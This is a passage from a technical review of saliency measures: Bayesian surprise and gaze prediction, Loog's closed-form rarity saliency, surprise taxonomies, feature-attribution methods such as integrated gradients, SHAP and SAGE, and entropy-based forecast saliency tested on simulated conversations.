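Itti and Baldi's example is a screen of randomly coloured pixels, like the "snow" on an untuned analogue television. Each frame is full of contrast and differs from the last, so the snow keeps every detector of colour, edges and motion active, but a viewer soon finds it boring.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the screen has 100 × 100 pixels and snow makes each one black or white with equal probability. Any given frame of snow then has a probability of 2 to the power −10,000, so every frame carries about 10,000 bits of Shannon surprise. Now suppose the viewer considers only two hypotheses, that the television is showing a programme or snow, and gives snow a prior probability of 1/1,024. The first frame makes the viewer practically certain of snow, so its Bayesian surprise is about log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The second frame is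 just as random but barely changes the viewer's belief, so its Bayesian surprise is almost zero.

Itti and Baldi make the same argument against outlier detection, which flags any observation with a low probability under the best current model. If two competing hypotheses give an observation the same very low probability, the observation doesn't help to decide between them, and its Bayesian surprise is zero. Outlier detection would still direct attention to it.

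The result depends on the observer's hypotheses. A viewer with no hypothesis for random noise might keep revising beliefs about the programme from frame to frame. The prior can also reflect the observer's goals, and Itti and Baldi suggest biasing it experimentally through instructions or earlier exposure. Their definition does not refer to a task, but a task can affect the score through the prior.

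### The test on human gaze

Itti and Baldi tested whether surprise attracts gaze by showing video clips to eight people. The 50 clips lasted just over 25 minutes in total and included crowded outdoor scenes by day and night, video games, news, sports and commercials. Each person watched a subset, and each clip had four viewers. The eye recordings contained 10,192 saccades, which are rapid eye movements between fixations.

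For every frame, the researchers computed six maps. Three measured static properties of the image: the variance of brightness, the density of edges and the entropy in small patches. The other three measured motion, saliency based on outliers, and Bayesian surprise. The surprise map used 72 detectors of colour, orientation, motion and similar features. A family of simple models described the likely output of each detector at each location, and the score was the change in belief about those models. This program used no information about objects or plots.

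At the start of each saccade, the researchers recorded each map's value at the location where the eye was about to land and at a random location. A useful map should have higher values where people look. The researchers scored each map by the KL divergence between the distribution of its values at human targets and the distribution at random ones. This use of KL divergence is separate from its role in the definition of surprise.

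Surprise had the highest score of the six, nearly 20% above outlier-based saliency and 60% above entropy, the best static measure. Motion came third. As an upper limit, the researchers also built a map from the gaze of the other three people who watched the same clip, and this predicted saccades better than any computed map. Some 72% of all saccades went to locations that were more surprising than average. The share rose as more people chose the same target:

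| Saccades included | Number of saccades | Share to locations of above-average surprise |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10,192 | 72% |
| At least two people agreed on the target | 7,948 | 76% |
| At least three agreed | 5,565 | 80% |
| All four agreed | 2,951 | 84% |

Itti and Baldi acknowledge that several people may choose the same target because it is visually unusual, because it interests them all, or both. Agreement between viewers therefore does not show that the stimulus alone attracted them.

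Boccignone (2016) gives a more general reason for caution, arguing in *A probabilistic tour of visual attention and gaze shift computational models* that low-level saliency probably correlates with gaze without causing it. In one photograph, viewers consistently look at two faces that do not stand out in colour, texture or brightness, and the model of Itti, Koch and Niebur misses them. Boccignone also describes a model by Tatler and Vincent that predicted gaze from habits of eye movement, such as the typical length and direction of saccades, without using the current image. It outperformed models based on saliency. Adding the same habits to a saliency model raised its predictive performance from 56% to 80%.

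Directors tend to put the action near the middle of the screen, where viewers look anyway. Itti and Baldi chose their comparison points uniformly across the screen, so their scores do not correct for this. Any map that responds to action could therefore look better than it is, and surprise's advantage over the static maps may be partly due to where things happen in films. The comparison with motion and outlier-based saliency is less affected, since those maps also respond to action. With only eight viewers, even very small p-values give little indication of how much the ranking would vary among other people.

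### Loog's closed form

Both approaches so far require the researcher to estimate a probability distribution from the image, a collection of images, or earlier frames. In the conference abstract *On an elementary definition of visual saliency*, Loog (2008) claimed that rarity does not require this step, because the probability of a feature at one location follows from measurements around that location, without any record of what else has been observed. Loog (2011) gives the general formula in *Information theoretic preattentive saliency*.

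The derivation is easiest for a signal along a line, such as brightness along one row of an image. Let x be a location and φ(x) the feature there.

1. Choose a location at random, with density p(x). If no location is special in advance, p(x) is the same everywhere.
2. A short interval of width dx around x then has probability p(x) dx.
3. Across this interval, the feature changes by |φ′(x)| dx, where φ′(x) is the slope. The same probability now covers a range of feature values of that width.
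4. The density of the feature value is the probability divided by the width, p(φ(x)) = p(x)/|φ′(x)|.

Taking minus the logarithm of this change-of-variables formula gives −log p(φ(x)) = −log p(x) + log |φ′(x)|. A steep slope therefore means high surprise. Where the signal changes quickly, it stays near any given value for only a short distance, so a randomly chosen location is unlikely to have a value close to that one.

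An image has two directions and usually several features per location. Let a be the list of changes in the features for a small step to the right, and b the list for a small step down. These lists are the two columns of the Jacobian matrix J. A small square in the image corresponds to a small parallelogram in the space of features, with sides proportional to a and b, and the ratio of the two areas is √det(JᵀJ). This replaces the slope, which gives Loog's formula:

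−log p(φ(x)) = −log p(x) + ½ log det(JᵀJ), where det(JᵀJ) = |a|²|b|² − (a·b)².

Everything on the right except p(x), which is usually a constant, can be calculated at x and its immediate surroundings. Loog then drops the constant and the logarithm, which does not affect the ranking, and uses det(JᵀJ) as the saliency map.

Loog and Lauze had already derived a special case in *The Improbability of Harris Interest Points* (2010). Their features are the brightness values around a location, weighted so that nearby pixels count more. With these features, the determinant is identical to a version of the Harris map, which engineers had used since the 1980s to find distinctive points for matching photographs of the same scene. At a corner, sliding the patch in any direction changes it, so the parallelogram has a large area. On a straight edge, sliding the patch along the edge changes almost nothing,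 so the area is close to zero.

The Harris map also responds to features other than corners. Loog and Lauze tested it on a pop-out display with one horizontal white stroke among dashed vertical lines, and it had a clear peak at the stroke. This closely links a tool designed for matching images to theories of human attention. In the 2011 paper, Loog reports that features loosely inspired by histograms of edge directions achieved state-of-the-art results on a benchmark for detecting regions of interest.

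### What the choice of features decides

Loog concluded in 2008 that the features, not the statistics of the scene, determine what is salient. A seemingly harmless change to a feature can therefore change the saliency map. For example, if brightness is 100 with a slope of 10 at one location, and 10 with a slope of 5 at another, the first location is more salient. If the feature is instead the natural logarithm of brightness, the slopes become 10/100 = 0.1 and 5/10 = 0.5, and the second location is more salient.

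This happens because the density of a continuous quantity depends on the scale used to measure it. KL divergence does not depend on the scale, which Itti and Baldi list among its advantages. An observer's Bayesian surprise is the same whether the hypotheses are about brightness or its logarithm.

There must also be at least as many features as directions. With brightness as the only feature of a two-dimensional image, a and b are single numbers, so det(JᵀJ) = a²b² − (ab)² = 0 everywhere and the map is blank.

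Loog and Lauze hold that knowledge about a task belongs in the choice of features. If absolute brightness is irrelevant to the task, they recommend switching to features that don't depend on it and leaving the definition of saliency unchanged. Rarity remains the general principle, but the resulting map is only as independent of the task as the features are.

### When the same feature value occurs in many places

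Step 3 of the derivation assumes that no other location has the same feature values. If others do, the probabilities add up, so the correct density is the sum of p(x)/|φ′(x)| over every location with those values.

A simple signal shows how much this can matter. It has 100 stretches of slope 10, each covering the values from 0 to 1, like the teeth of a saw, and one stretch of slope 5 covering the values from 2 to 3. Each steep stretch has length 0.1 and the gentle one has length 0.2, so the total length is 10.2 and p(x) = 1/10.2.

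| | Repeated stretches | Single stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stretches | 100 | 1 |
| Slope | 10 | 5 |
| Surprise from the local formula | 6.67 bits | 5.67 bits |
| Density of each value, counting all locations | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Surprise from that density | 0.03 bits | 5.67 bits |

The local formula ranks the repeated stretches higher because they are steeper, but the full density ranks the single stretch higher by a wide margin. The two methods agree on the single stretch. The local formula's value for the repeated ones is too high by log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, because it treats each of the 100 occurrences as the only one. Bruce and Tsotsos's method avoids this error by counting values across the whole image, so it is not local.

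Loog and Lauze do state the condition. Their proof requires the map from locations to features to be an embedding, which implies that no two locations have the same features. They also prove that their weighted patches satisfy it. The weights shrink with distance but never reach zero, so every patch contains the entire image, centered on a different location. Two patches could be identical only if the image matched a shifted copy of itself, which would make it repeat forever. Their assumptions rule this out by requiring the image to fade out at large distances.

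In practice this guarantee is weak. Two bricks in a wall may look the same to any observer, while their features differ only because of distant pixels with almost no weight. The condition holds, but the formula still gives every brick corner a high score, as if each were unique. The theorem is correct, but it defines a location as "rare" if no other location matches it exactly, whereas in ordinary use a thing is rare if few others resemble it.

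Raman and colleagues restate Loog's general formula with the requirement that the feature map be continuously differentiable, meaning that its slopes exist and change without jumps. This requirement is not enough, because the sawtooth signal would still repeat values even if its teeth were rounded off to make it smooth. Repeated values matter when Raman and colleagues apply the formula to forecasts, because their only feature is the forecast's entropy, a single number that can easily return to the same value.

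### When two measures of surprise are the same

Psychologists and neuroscientists use many more definitions of surprise. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 of them in one mathematical framework. Its opening example is someone who expects a sunny day, opens the curtains and finds the street covered in snow. The person may be surprised because their prediction was wrong, or because they now have to trust the weather forecast less. The taxonomy sorts the definitions into four categories by what they measure.

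| Category | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction surprise | Mismatch between a prediction and an observation | Shannon surprise |
| Change-point detection surprise | How likely it is that the environment has changed | Bayes factor surprise |
| Confidence-corrected surprise | Mismatch, taking into account how confident the observer was | Confidence-corrected surprise |
| Information gain surprise | How much the observation changes beliefs | Bayesian surprise |

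Bayes factor surprise is the probability of an observation under the observer's original belief, divided by its probability under the current belief. Suppose an observer draws coloured balls from an urn that someone else occasionally replaces. Before any draws, the observer's probabilities were 60% red, 10% blue and 30% green. After many green balls, they are 10% red, 5% blue and 85% green. Blue is now the least likely colour, so it has the highest Shannon surprise, 4.3 bits against 3.3 for red. But a red ball is stronger evidence of a new urn, because its Bayes factor surprise is 0.6/0.1 = 6, compared with 0.1/0.05 = 2 for blue.

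The Bayes factor also determines how much the observer should revise their belief. If the chance of a new urn before each draw is 10%, a red ball raises it to 40%. In the best new belief, 40% of the weight is then on starting again from the original belief and 60% on continuing from the current one.

Modirshanechi and colleagues call two measures indistinguishable if one is always a strictly increasing function of the other, so that both rank all observations in the same order under every possible belief. No experiment can then show that a brain signal follows one measure and not the other, unless the researcher assumes a particular relation between the signal and the measure, such as a linear one. Shannon surprise and Bayesian surprise are distinguishable, because the first two rows of the coin table have the same Shannon surprise but different Bayesian surprise.

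Other pairs are indistinguishable only under certain conditions. If the original belief makes every outcome equally likely, the numerator of the Bayes factor is constant, so the factor rises exactly when Shannon surprise rises. This condition holds in 11 of the 13 types of experiment that Modirshanechi and colleagues list, including the popular oddball task, in which a rare stimulus interrupts a series of frequent ones. Researchers using those designs cannot tell whether a response reflects an improbable event or evidence of a change. The urn example avoids the problem because its original probabilities are unequal.

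### Mutual information surprise

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, argue that none of the usual measures is adequate for autonomous systems, such as robots that run laboratory experiments. They illustrate their objection to Shannon surprise with a dartboard on which a dart is equally likely to land anywhere. As with television snow, every outcome is very improbable, but nobody learns anything from it.

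They also object to Bayesian surprise because an observer with a lot of data becomes "stubborn". Their example is Samuel Ting's discovery of the J particle, which lasted unusually long for a particle of its class. One such observation would barely change a belief based on many earlier particles, so its Bayesian surprise would be low even though the discovery was important.

That criticism is fair if the observer's only hypotheses concern the average lifetime of known particles. It is weaker if they include the possibility of a new kind of particle. With a coin, an observer who considers only values of θ near one half learns little from ten heads in a row. But an observer who believes the coin is either fair or two-headed, and gives the second possibility a probability of 0.1%, would raise that probability to 51% after the same ten heads. The stubbornness therefore comes partly from the choice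 of hypotheses, though in practice it is hard to list every relevant hypothesis in advance.

Wang and colleagues propose measuring how new observations change the mutual information between a system's inputs and outputs. Mutual information is the entropy of the output minus the entropy that remains once the input is known. If a heater has two settings, used equally often, and each always produces a different temperature, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the thermostat breaks and the temperature no longer depends on the setting, further observations bring the estimate down towards zero. Unlike Shannon and Bayesian surprise, which range only from zero upwards, this measure can be positive or negative, depending on whether the new data make the relation between input and output clearer or less clear.

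They add a statistical test for deciding when a change is large enough to act on, and rules for how to respond, such as taking different samples or splitting the process in two. In simulations, including one that estimated a changing pollution map, a system with these rules was more stable and more accurate than systems based on the older measures. The simulations tested the measure and the rules together, so they do not show how much the measure contributes by itself.

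The proposal is also less suited to saliency maps than to monitoring a system over time. Wang and colleagues criticise Shannon and Bayesian surprise for scoring one observation at a time, but a saliency map needs a separate score for each pixel, word or moment.

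## Task-specific attribution: ranking inputs by their effect on an output or a loss

A trained model f maps inputs x₁, …, x_d to a number, such as the score for "dog". Task-specific attribution gives each input a share of that number or of the resulting loss. Almost every method changes inputs and measures the effect. The methods differ in how far they change an input, what they replace it with, and how they treat the other inputs.

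### Methods based on the model's output

The gradient measures the effect of a very small change. The saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues show its absolute value, |∂S_c/∂x_i|, for each pixel i and a given category c. In a colour image, each pixel gets the largest value among its three colour channels. One backward pass through the network gives the values for all pixels.

Such maps were used to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest, to test whether they fall on the right object. With five guesses per image, the error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network that was never trained on object locations. However, a map can fall on the right object and still rank its parts wrongly.

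The gradient can also miss an input that matters, because a score may stop rising once an input is large enough. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

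Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, which represents the absence of information, to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The method doesn't require the true answer and takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

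The choice of baseline can determine the result. For image classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image. Suppose a classifier detects black dots, and its input is a white image with one black pixel. With a black baseline, x_i − x′_i is 0 at that pixel, so the pixel's score is 0 even though the classifier's output depends on it. With a white baseline, that pixel receives all of the attribution because it is the only one that differs from the baseline.

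Occlusion makes a larger change and needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. A region's score is the output for the intact image minus the output with that region covered. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the classifier's answer became "tennis ball". They plotted the probability of the correct category, so they needed the label. The same procedure works without a label if the researcher tracks the model's top-ranked category instead.

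Covering one region at a time can fail when two regions carry the same information, since the model can still read it from the other. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by considering every combination of inputs. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known. The Shapley value of input i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

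where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. In other words, someone reveals the inputs one by one in a random order, and each input gets the change in expected output at the moment of its own appearance, averaged over all orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use this formula in their method SHAP, which explains single predictions and needs no true answer. There are 2 to the power d sets, so in practice SHAP relies on sampling or other approximations.

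For a linear model with independent inputs, the formula reduces to φ_i = w_i(x_i − E[x_i]), the input's weight times the difference between its value and its average. An unusual value can therefore raise a task-specific score too, but an input with weight 0 scores 0 however unusual its value is.

Two small functions show how much the methods' scores can differ. The first, min(x₁, x₂), equals the smaller input. The second, min(1, x₁ + x₂), reaches its maximum when either input is 1. The baseline is 0 for both inputs, and each cell gives the scores of x₁ and x₂.

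| Method | min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 | min(1, x₁ + x₂) at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Each of these numbers is correct for what its method measures. Sundararajan and colleagues use the first function to compare their method with Shapley values, and they concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

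Attribution methods also disagree on real models. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist so that papers that show a heatmap also report choices such as the baseline.

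Some researchers have tried to choose among attribution methods using axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution should have. Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values satisfy one such list. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed a similar uniqueness for integrated gradients, but others later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that each single out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods. If two methods are each unique under their own axioms, a user still has to decide which axioms suit the question.

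### Methods based on the loss

An input can have a strong effect on a model's output and still make its predictions worse. To detect this, a method has to compare predictions with true answers. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, do so with SAGE, which keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the expected output with the reduction in expected loss:

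v(S) = E[loss with no inputs] − E[loss with only the inputs in S].

SAGE gives each input one score for a whole dataset, and the scores add up to the model's total improvement over a constant prediction. It needs the true answer for every example. An input that makes the model's predictions worse can get a negative score.

Covert and colleagues illustrate the benefit with data from a bank's marketing campaign. They corrupted one input at a time, for instance by shifting the month by one, and the model's accuracy fell. The month's SAGE value was then much lower than on the original data, which pointed to the source of the problem. A method based only on outputs could have shown that the month still influenced the predictions, but not that it was now making them worse.

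They also tested whether the scores predict how useful a group of inputs is. For each of five datasets, they drew several thousand random groups of inputs, trained a new model on each group, and correlated the group's total score with the model's performance. The correlation for SAGE was 0.994 on the bank data but only 0.487 on images of handwritten digits. A much simpler method, which shuffles one input at a time and measures the rise in loss, gave nearly the same correlations, 0.992 and 0.486. Scoring each input by retraining the model without it gave a correlation of −0.454 on the digits, because neighbouring pixels can replace any single missing one. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against retraining without single inputs than for choosing SAGE over shuffling.

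Series Saliency applies a loss to a single forecast. Pan, Hu and Zhu (2020), in *Series Saliency*, arrange several time series as a grid of moments and variables, X, and make a degraded copy, X̂, for example by adding noise or blur. A mask M assigns every cell a number between 0 and 1, which sets how far the copy replaces the original:

X̃ = M × X̂ + (1 − M) × X, cell by cell.

The method then uses the mask in two steps:

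1. **Training.** It adjusts the model and the mask together to minimise the forecast error plus penalties for large and uneven masks. Here the degraded inputs serve as extra training data, and they improved forecasts in most of the settings tested.
2. **Interpretation.** It freezes the model, picks one example and adjusts only the mask. The objective is now minus the forecast error plus the same penalties, so the result is a small, smooth mask that makes the forecast as bad as possible. Cells with high mask values count as salient.

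Raman and colleagues describe the saliency mask in their preprint as minimising the error. This fits the training step in the 2020 version but not the interpretation step. Pan, Hu and Chen also mention a change of objective for interpretation in the conference version, *Two Birds with One Stone* (2021).

Both steps require the true future, and in the second it affects which inputs the mask covers. In the earlier example, the forecast was 20 degrees and the day reached 23, giving a squared error of 9. Degrading input P lowers the forecast to 17 and raises the error to 36. Degrading input Q raises the forecast to 23 and removes the error. Each input moves the forecast by 3 degrees, but the mask will cover P and not Q. If the day had reached only 17 degrees, the mask would cover Q instead, even though the inputs and the model would be the same. This dependence on the outcome is appropriate for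 explaining the error but not for explaining the forecast.

### An alarm and a switch

This example contrasts surprise-based saliency with task-specific attribution. A model predicts whether a machine is running. Alarm A rings 1% of the time and is unrelated to the machine. Switch B is on half the time, and the machine runs exactly when the switch is on. The model has learned this, so its log loss is 0.

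| | Alarm A | Switch B |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Rings | Is on |
| Shannon surprise of the event | 6.64 bits | 1 bit |
| Average surprise of the input (entropy) | 0.08 bits | 1 bit |
| Average log loss without the input | 0 bits | 1 bit |

When the alarm rings while the switch is on, the alarm is by far the more surprising observation. Yet disconnecting the alarm would not increase the model's loss. Without the switch, the model can only give each answer a probability of one half, so its loss is 1 bit every time.

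The alarm is silent 99% of the time, and silence has a surprise of only 0.0145 bits, so the alarm's average surprise in the third row is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits. The two accounts rank the inputs differently when the alarm rings, but both rank the switch first when surprise is averaged over all occasions.

That agreement is partly luck, since an alarm that rang half the time for no reason would have an average surprise of 1 bit and still be useless. But the two averages do have a fixed relation. When a model's probabilities are correct, the average reduction in log loss from an input X is the mutual information between X and the target Y:

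I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

The last term is the uncertainty about the input that remains once you know the target. For a discrete input, such as one that is either on or off, this term is never negative, so the mutual information can't exceed the input's entropy. Knowing whether the machine runs removes none of the 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the alarm, so the mutual information is 0. It removes all the uncertainty about the switch, so the mutual information there is 1 bit.

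The same limit applies to SAGE. Covert and colleagues show that, with log loss and an optimal model, the SAGE value of an input X_i is a weighted average of I(Y; X_i | X_S), the information that X_i adds about Y when the inputs in S are already known, over different sets S. Each term is at most the entropy of X_i, so the SAGE value is too.

Considering every set of inputs matters when inputs work together. Suppose a lamp has two switches, each independently on half the time, and is lit when exactly one of them is on. Either switch alone gives 0 bits of information about the lamp but adds 1 bit once the other is known, so each has a SAGE value of 0.5 bits. Now suppose the lamp follows a single switch, and the two inputs are exact copies of that switch. Each input gives 1 bit alone but adds 0 bits once the other is known, so each again has a value of 0.5 bits. If surprise is computed separately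 for each input, it is the same in both cases, and the same for two fair coin flips unrelated to the lamp.

A similar limit holds for single observations. If an input has the value x and the outcome turns out to be y, a correct model's log loss falls by

log₂ [p(y | x) / p(y)] = −log₂ p(x) + log₂ p(x | y).

The first term on the right is the surprise of the observation, and the second is at most 0, so an observation can contribute no more than its surprise to a correct prediction. Alarm A has a high limit but contributes nothing. A fire alarm that rings on 1% of nights, exactly when there is a fire, reaches the limit, because the loss falls from 6.64 bits to 0 when it rings. Averaged over all nights, however, it reduces the loss by only 0.08 bits. A global method such as SAGE would therefore give it a low score, even though no other input matters as much on the night of a fire.

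These results assume that the model's probabilities are correct and its inputs are discrete. A model with wrong probabilities can improve by more than the surprise of an observation if its earlier prediction was bad enough. For continuous inputs such as temperature, differential entropy can be negative while mutual information cannot, so entropy no longer sets an upper limit on usefulness.

### Objections to error-based saliency

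Raman and colleagues raise several objections to task-specific attribution. They direct most of their criticism at Series Saliency, and parts of it do not apply to other methods. A further objection is that some maps look convincing but do not depend on the model. This has to be settled by experiments and comes up in a later section.

The choice of error metric can change how inputs are ranked. Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand perfectly for ten days. Without temperature, it would be wrong by 10 units on one day and right on the others. Without the day of the week, it would be wrong by 2 units every day. Mean absolute error makes the day of the week more important (2 against 1), while mean squared error makes temperature more important (10 against 4). But the choice need not be arbitrary. A grid operator may tolerate many small errors and fear a single large one, which is a good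 reason to square the errors. If nobody can specify how harmful an error is, log loss is a reasonable default, because it rewards correct probabilities and links the scores to mutual information.

Surprise-based saliency also requires choices. Under Loog's formula, replacing brightness with its logarithm can reverse a ranking. SAGE, the task-specific measure, is less arbitrary in this respect because its values do not change under such a conversion if the model reverses it before use. For example, the SAGE values for such a medical model are the same whether it receives gene counts or their logarithms.

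Their objection about the true outcome applies only to methods based on a loss. Even Series Saliency could avoid the problem by measuring how much the degraded inputs change the forecast, instead of comparing the forecast with the true future. In the temperature example, P and Q would then score the same. Needing true answers is not a defect in SAGE, because its purpose is to find which inputs help a model on data with known outcomes.

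The objection about unrealistic inputs is more serious. Raman and colleagues point out that randomly replacing parts of a recorded movement can produce physically impossible motions, and a model's output for such an input may be poor evidence of its normal behaviour. Sundararajan and colleagues had raised the same concern about tests that scramble pixels, since a score might drop only because the altered image was unlike anything in the network's training data. Occlusion and the usual forms of SHAP and SAGE make large replacements, which the gradient avoids. Raman and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing only real stretches of a recording.

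Task-specific attribution methods can also avoid impossible combinations of inputs by drawing missing inputs from their distribution conditional on the known ones, rather than independently of them. If a form gives someone's height as 180 centimetres and the height in inches is missing, conditional replacement inserts 71 inches, whereas independent replacement might insert 60. Both SHAP and SAGE use conditional replacement in their definitions. Covert and colleagues also prove that, for log loss and squared error, if the full model is optimal, conditional replacement makes the model with missing inputs optimal for the inputs that remain.

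Conditional replacement has two drawbacks. Conditional distributions are hard to estimate when there are many inputs, so the standard algorithms for SHAP and SAGE fall back on independent replacement. Conditional replacement also changes what the scores mean. Suppose a light is on exactly when switch B is on, and the model receives both signals but uses only the switch. With independent replacement, the switch gets 1 bit and the light 0. With conditional replacement, each gets 0.5 bits, because the light reveals the position of the switch. The first result is better for an engineer who wants to know which signal the model uses, and the second is better for a scientist who wants to know which signals are informative. As Sarpong and Commey note, the two versions agree when the inputs are independent, which real inputs rarely are.

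Series Saliency is slow because it has to fit a new mask for every example, and each mask describes only that example instead of a general pattern. Simonyan and colleagues' method needs no mask or fitting, and for images Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate network that produces masks for new pictures directly. Some other methods are also slow. Raman and colleagues report that DeepSHAP, an approximation of SHAP for neural networks, took 13.5 minutes to explain the predicted average in one scenario and 26.3 minutes in another. To find general patterns, SAGE directly scores inputs across a whole dataset. Covert and colleagues report that averaging SHAP explanations of individual losses took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations to reach the same values.

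Finally, Raman and colleagues object that SHAP and gradient methods explain a single number instead of a whole predicted distribution. They therefore had to apply these methods separately to the predicted averages and standard deviations, and they say this made the comparison with their own method unfair. But the entropy of a forecast is a single number that summarizes the entire distribution, so a researcher could calculate its gradient or Shapley values. For a normal distribution, which is a common case, entropy has a simple formula that is easy to differentiate. Existing tools therefore need a suitable output to explain, which is a smaller problem than having no way to handle distributions.

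The user's question often specifies the task. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to a lighthouse keeper whose income is low but common. The occupation is the most surprising entry on the form, but if the model ignores occupation, that entry had no effect on the refusal. Only a measure tied to the decision will identify the income instead. The applicant still can't learn from the score what would happen if they earned more, because a better-paid job might also change their debts or address. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these methods describe causal effects only under further assumptions, which researchers rarely state.

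## Saliency as a change in what the model forecasts

A forecasting model can produce a new forecast whenever new observations arrive. Forecast-based saliency looks for the important moments in a recording by tracking how the forecast changes. It needs a measure of how large a change is, and Raman and colleagues use the change in the forecast's uncertainty.

In the running example, two pedestrians walk towards each other. While both walk straight ahead, a model trained on many such encounters gives a substantial probability to each way of passing. When one steps aside, only one way remains likely. The model's uncertainty about the next few seconds falls, which makes that moment salient.

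### From a sliding window to a squared slope

The method has four steps:

1. **Fix a future window.** A person chooses the stretch of time to explain, such as the seconds in which one speaker takes over from another.
2. **Slide an observed window.** A window of fixed length moves through the recording before that event, one step at a time. At each position, the model receives only the observations inside it.
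3. **Compute the entropy.** The model predicts a distribution for the future window. Let h(t) be its differential entropy when the observed window ends at time t.
4. **Apply Loog's formula.** The entropy serves as the feature, and time takes the place of location in an image.

Loog's det(JᵀJ) measures how quickly a list of features changes from one location to the next. Here the location is a single time index and the only feature is the entropy, so J has one entry, dh/dt, and the formula becomes

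S(t) = (dh/dt)².

The saliency of a moment is therefore the squared slope of the entropy h. In a recording with separate frames, the difference in entropy between neighbouring frames replaces the slope. If h is 6, 6, 4 and 4 bits in four successive frames, the saliency is 4 at the drop and 0 elsewhere.

Squaring removes the sign, so an observation that makes the future less certain scores as highly as one that makes it more certain by the same amount. It also favours sudden changes. A fall of 2 bits in one step scores 4, but the same fall spread evenly over two steps scores 1 at each.

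Loog designed his formula to measure rarity, but its connection to rarity is weak here. If the entropy swings between 2 and 4 bits a dozen times, every swing gets a high score even though the values are common, as with the sawtooth signal. In such a recording, the squared slope is still a sensible measure of how fast the entropy changes, but it doesn't measure surprise in Loog's sense.

The preprint assigns saliency to whole windows, while the conference version assigns it to single time steps. The difference matters because moving a 30-frame window forward by one frame adds a new frame and drops the oldest. A brief cue can therefore change the forecast twice, when it enters the window and when it leaves 30 frames later. Unless later frames carry the same information, the entropy rises again when the cue leaves, and the score marks that moment as salient even though nothing happened then.

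### The entropy of a predicted future

For a normal (Gaussian) distribution over d numbers, the entropy is

h = ½ log[(2πe)ᵈ det K],

where the covariance matrix K describes how widely each number varies and how they vary together. If the model treats the numbers as independent, halving the standard deviation of one of them lowers the entropy by 1 bit. The mean does not appear in the formula, so moving the whole forecast to a different place leaves the entropy unchanged.

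Many forecasting models predict the future one step at a time. They predict a distribution for the first step, sample a value from it, and feed that value back in to predict the next step. The entropy of the whole path is the sum of the entropies of its steps, each averaged over all the ways the earlier steps could have gone. Raman and colleagues suggest skipping the averaging and adding up the entropies along one sampled path. They justify this by arguing that a well-trained model's internal state already contains everything relevant from the earlier steps.

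That shortcut can go wrong when one branch of the future is more uncertain than another. Suppose a cyclist is equally likely to turn left or right. The left road leads to one exit and the right road to four equally likely ones. The true entropy is 1 + ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 2 bits, but a single path gives 1 bit if the sample goes left and 3 bits if it goes right. Chance alone could then make the estimates for two neighbouring windows with identical forecasts differ by 2 bits, giving a score of 4. Averaging over many sampled paths fixes this but takes longer.

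When the observed window ends well before the future window begins, a step-by-step model also has to predict the gap, and errors can build up there. In the preprint, Raman and colleagues propose giving the model the length of the gap as an input, so that it can start predicting at the beginning of the future window.

In the two real scenarios where DeepSHAP took many minutes, producing the forecasts took 50 milliseconds in one and 2.5 seconds in the other. Computing the saliency took another 2 and 33 milliseconds, respectively.

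### Tests on conversations and traffic

The main test uses a simulated group conversation. Listeners face the speaker, and a listener who wants to talk nods. The speaker then turns to that listener and hands over. Every speaker hands over once to the neighbour on the left and once to the neighbour on the right, so while someone is talking and nobody has nodded, the data contain two possible continuations.

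Raman and colleagues analyse an example in which a listener starts to nod at frame 138, and this determines who will speak in frames 183 to 228. They slid a 30-frame window over the preceding 100 frames. They assumed a perfect forecaster by fitting a normal distribution to the futures that could follow each window. Saliency was highest at frame 138 and fell once the nod was under way. The conference version names frames 138 and 139 and describes the result as full accuracy.

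The height of that peak is arbitrary. A completely certain future has a standard deviation of zero and an entropy of minus infinity, so the researchers set the standard deviation to 10⁻¹⁰ instead. Choosing 10⁻⁵ would make the fall in entropy 11.5 nats smaller for each feature that becomes certain, but the peak would stay in the same place.

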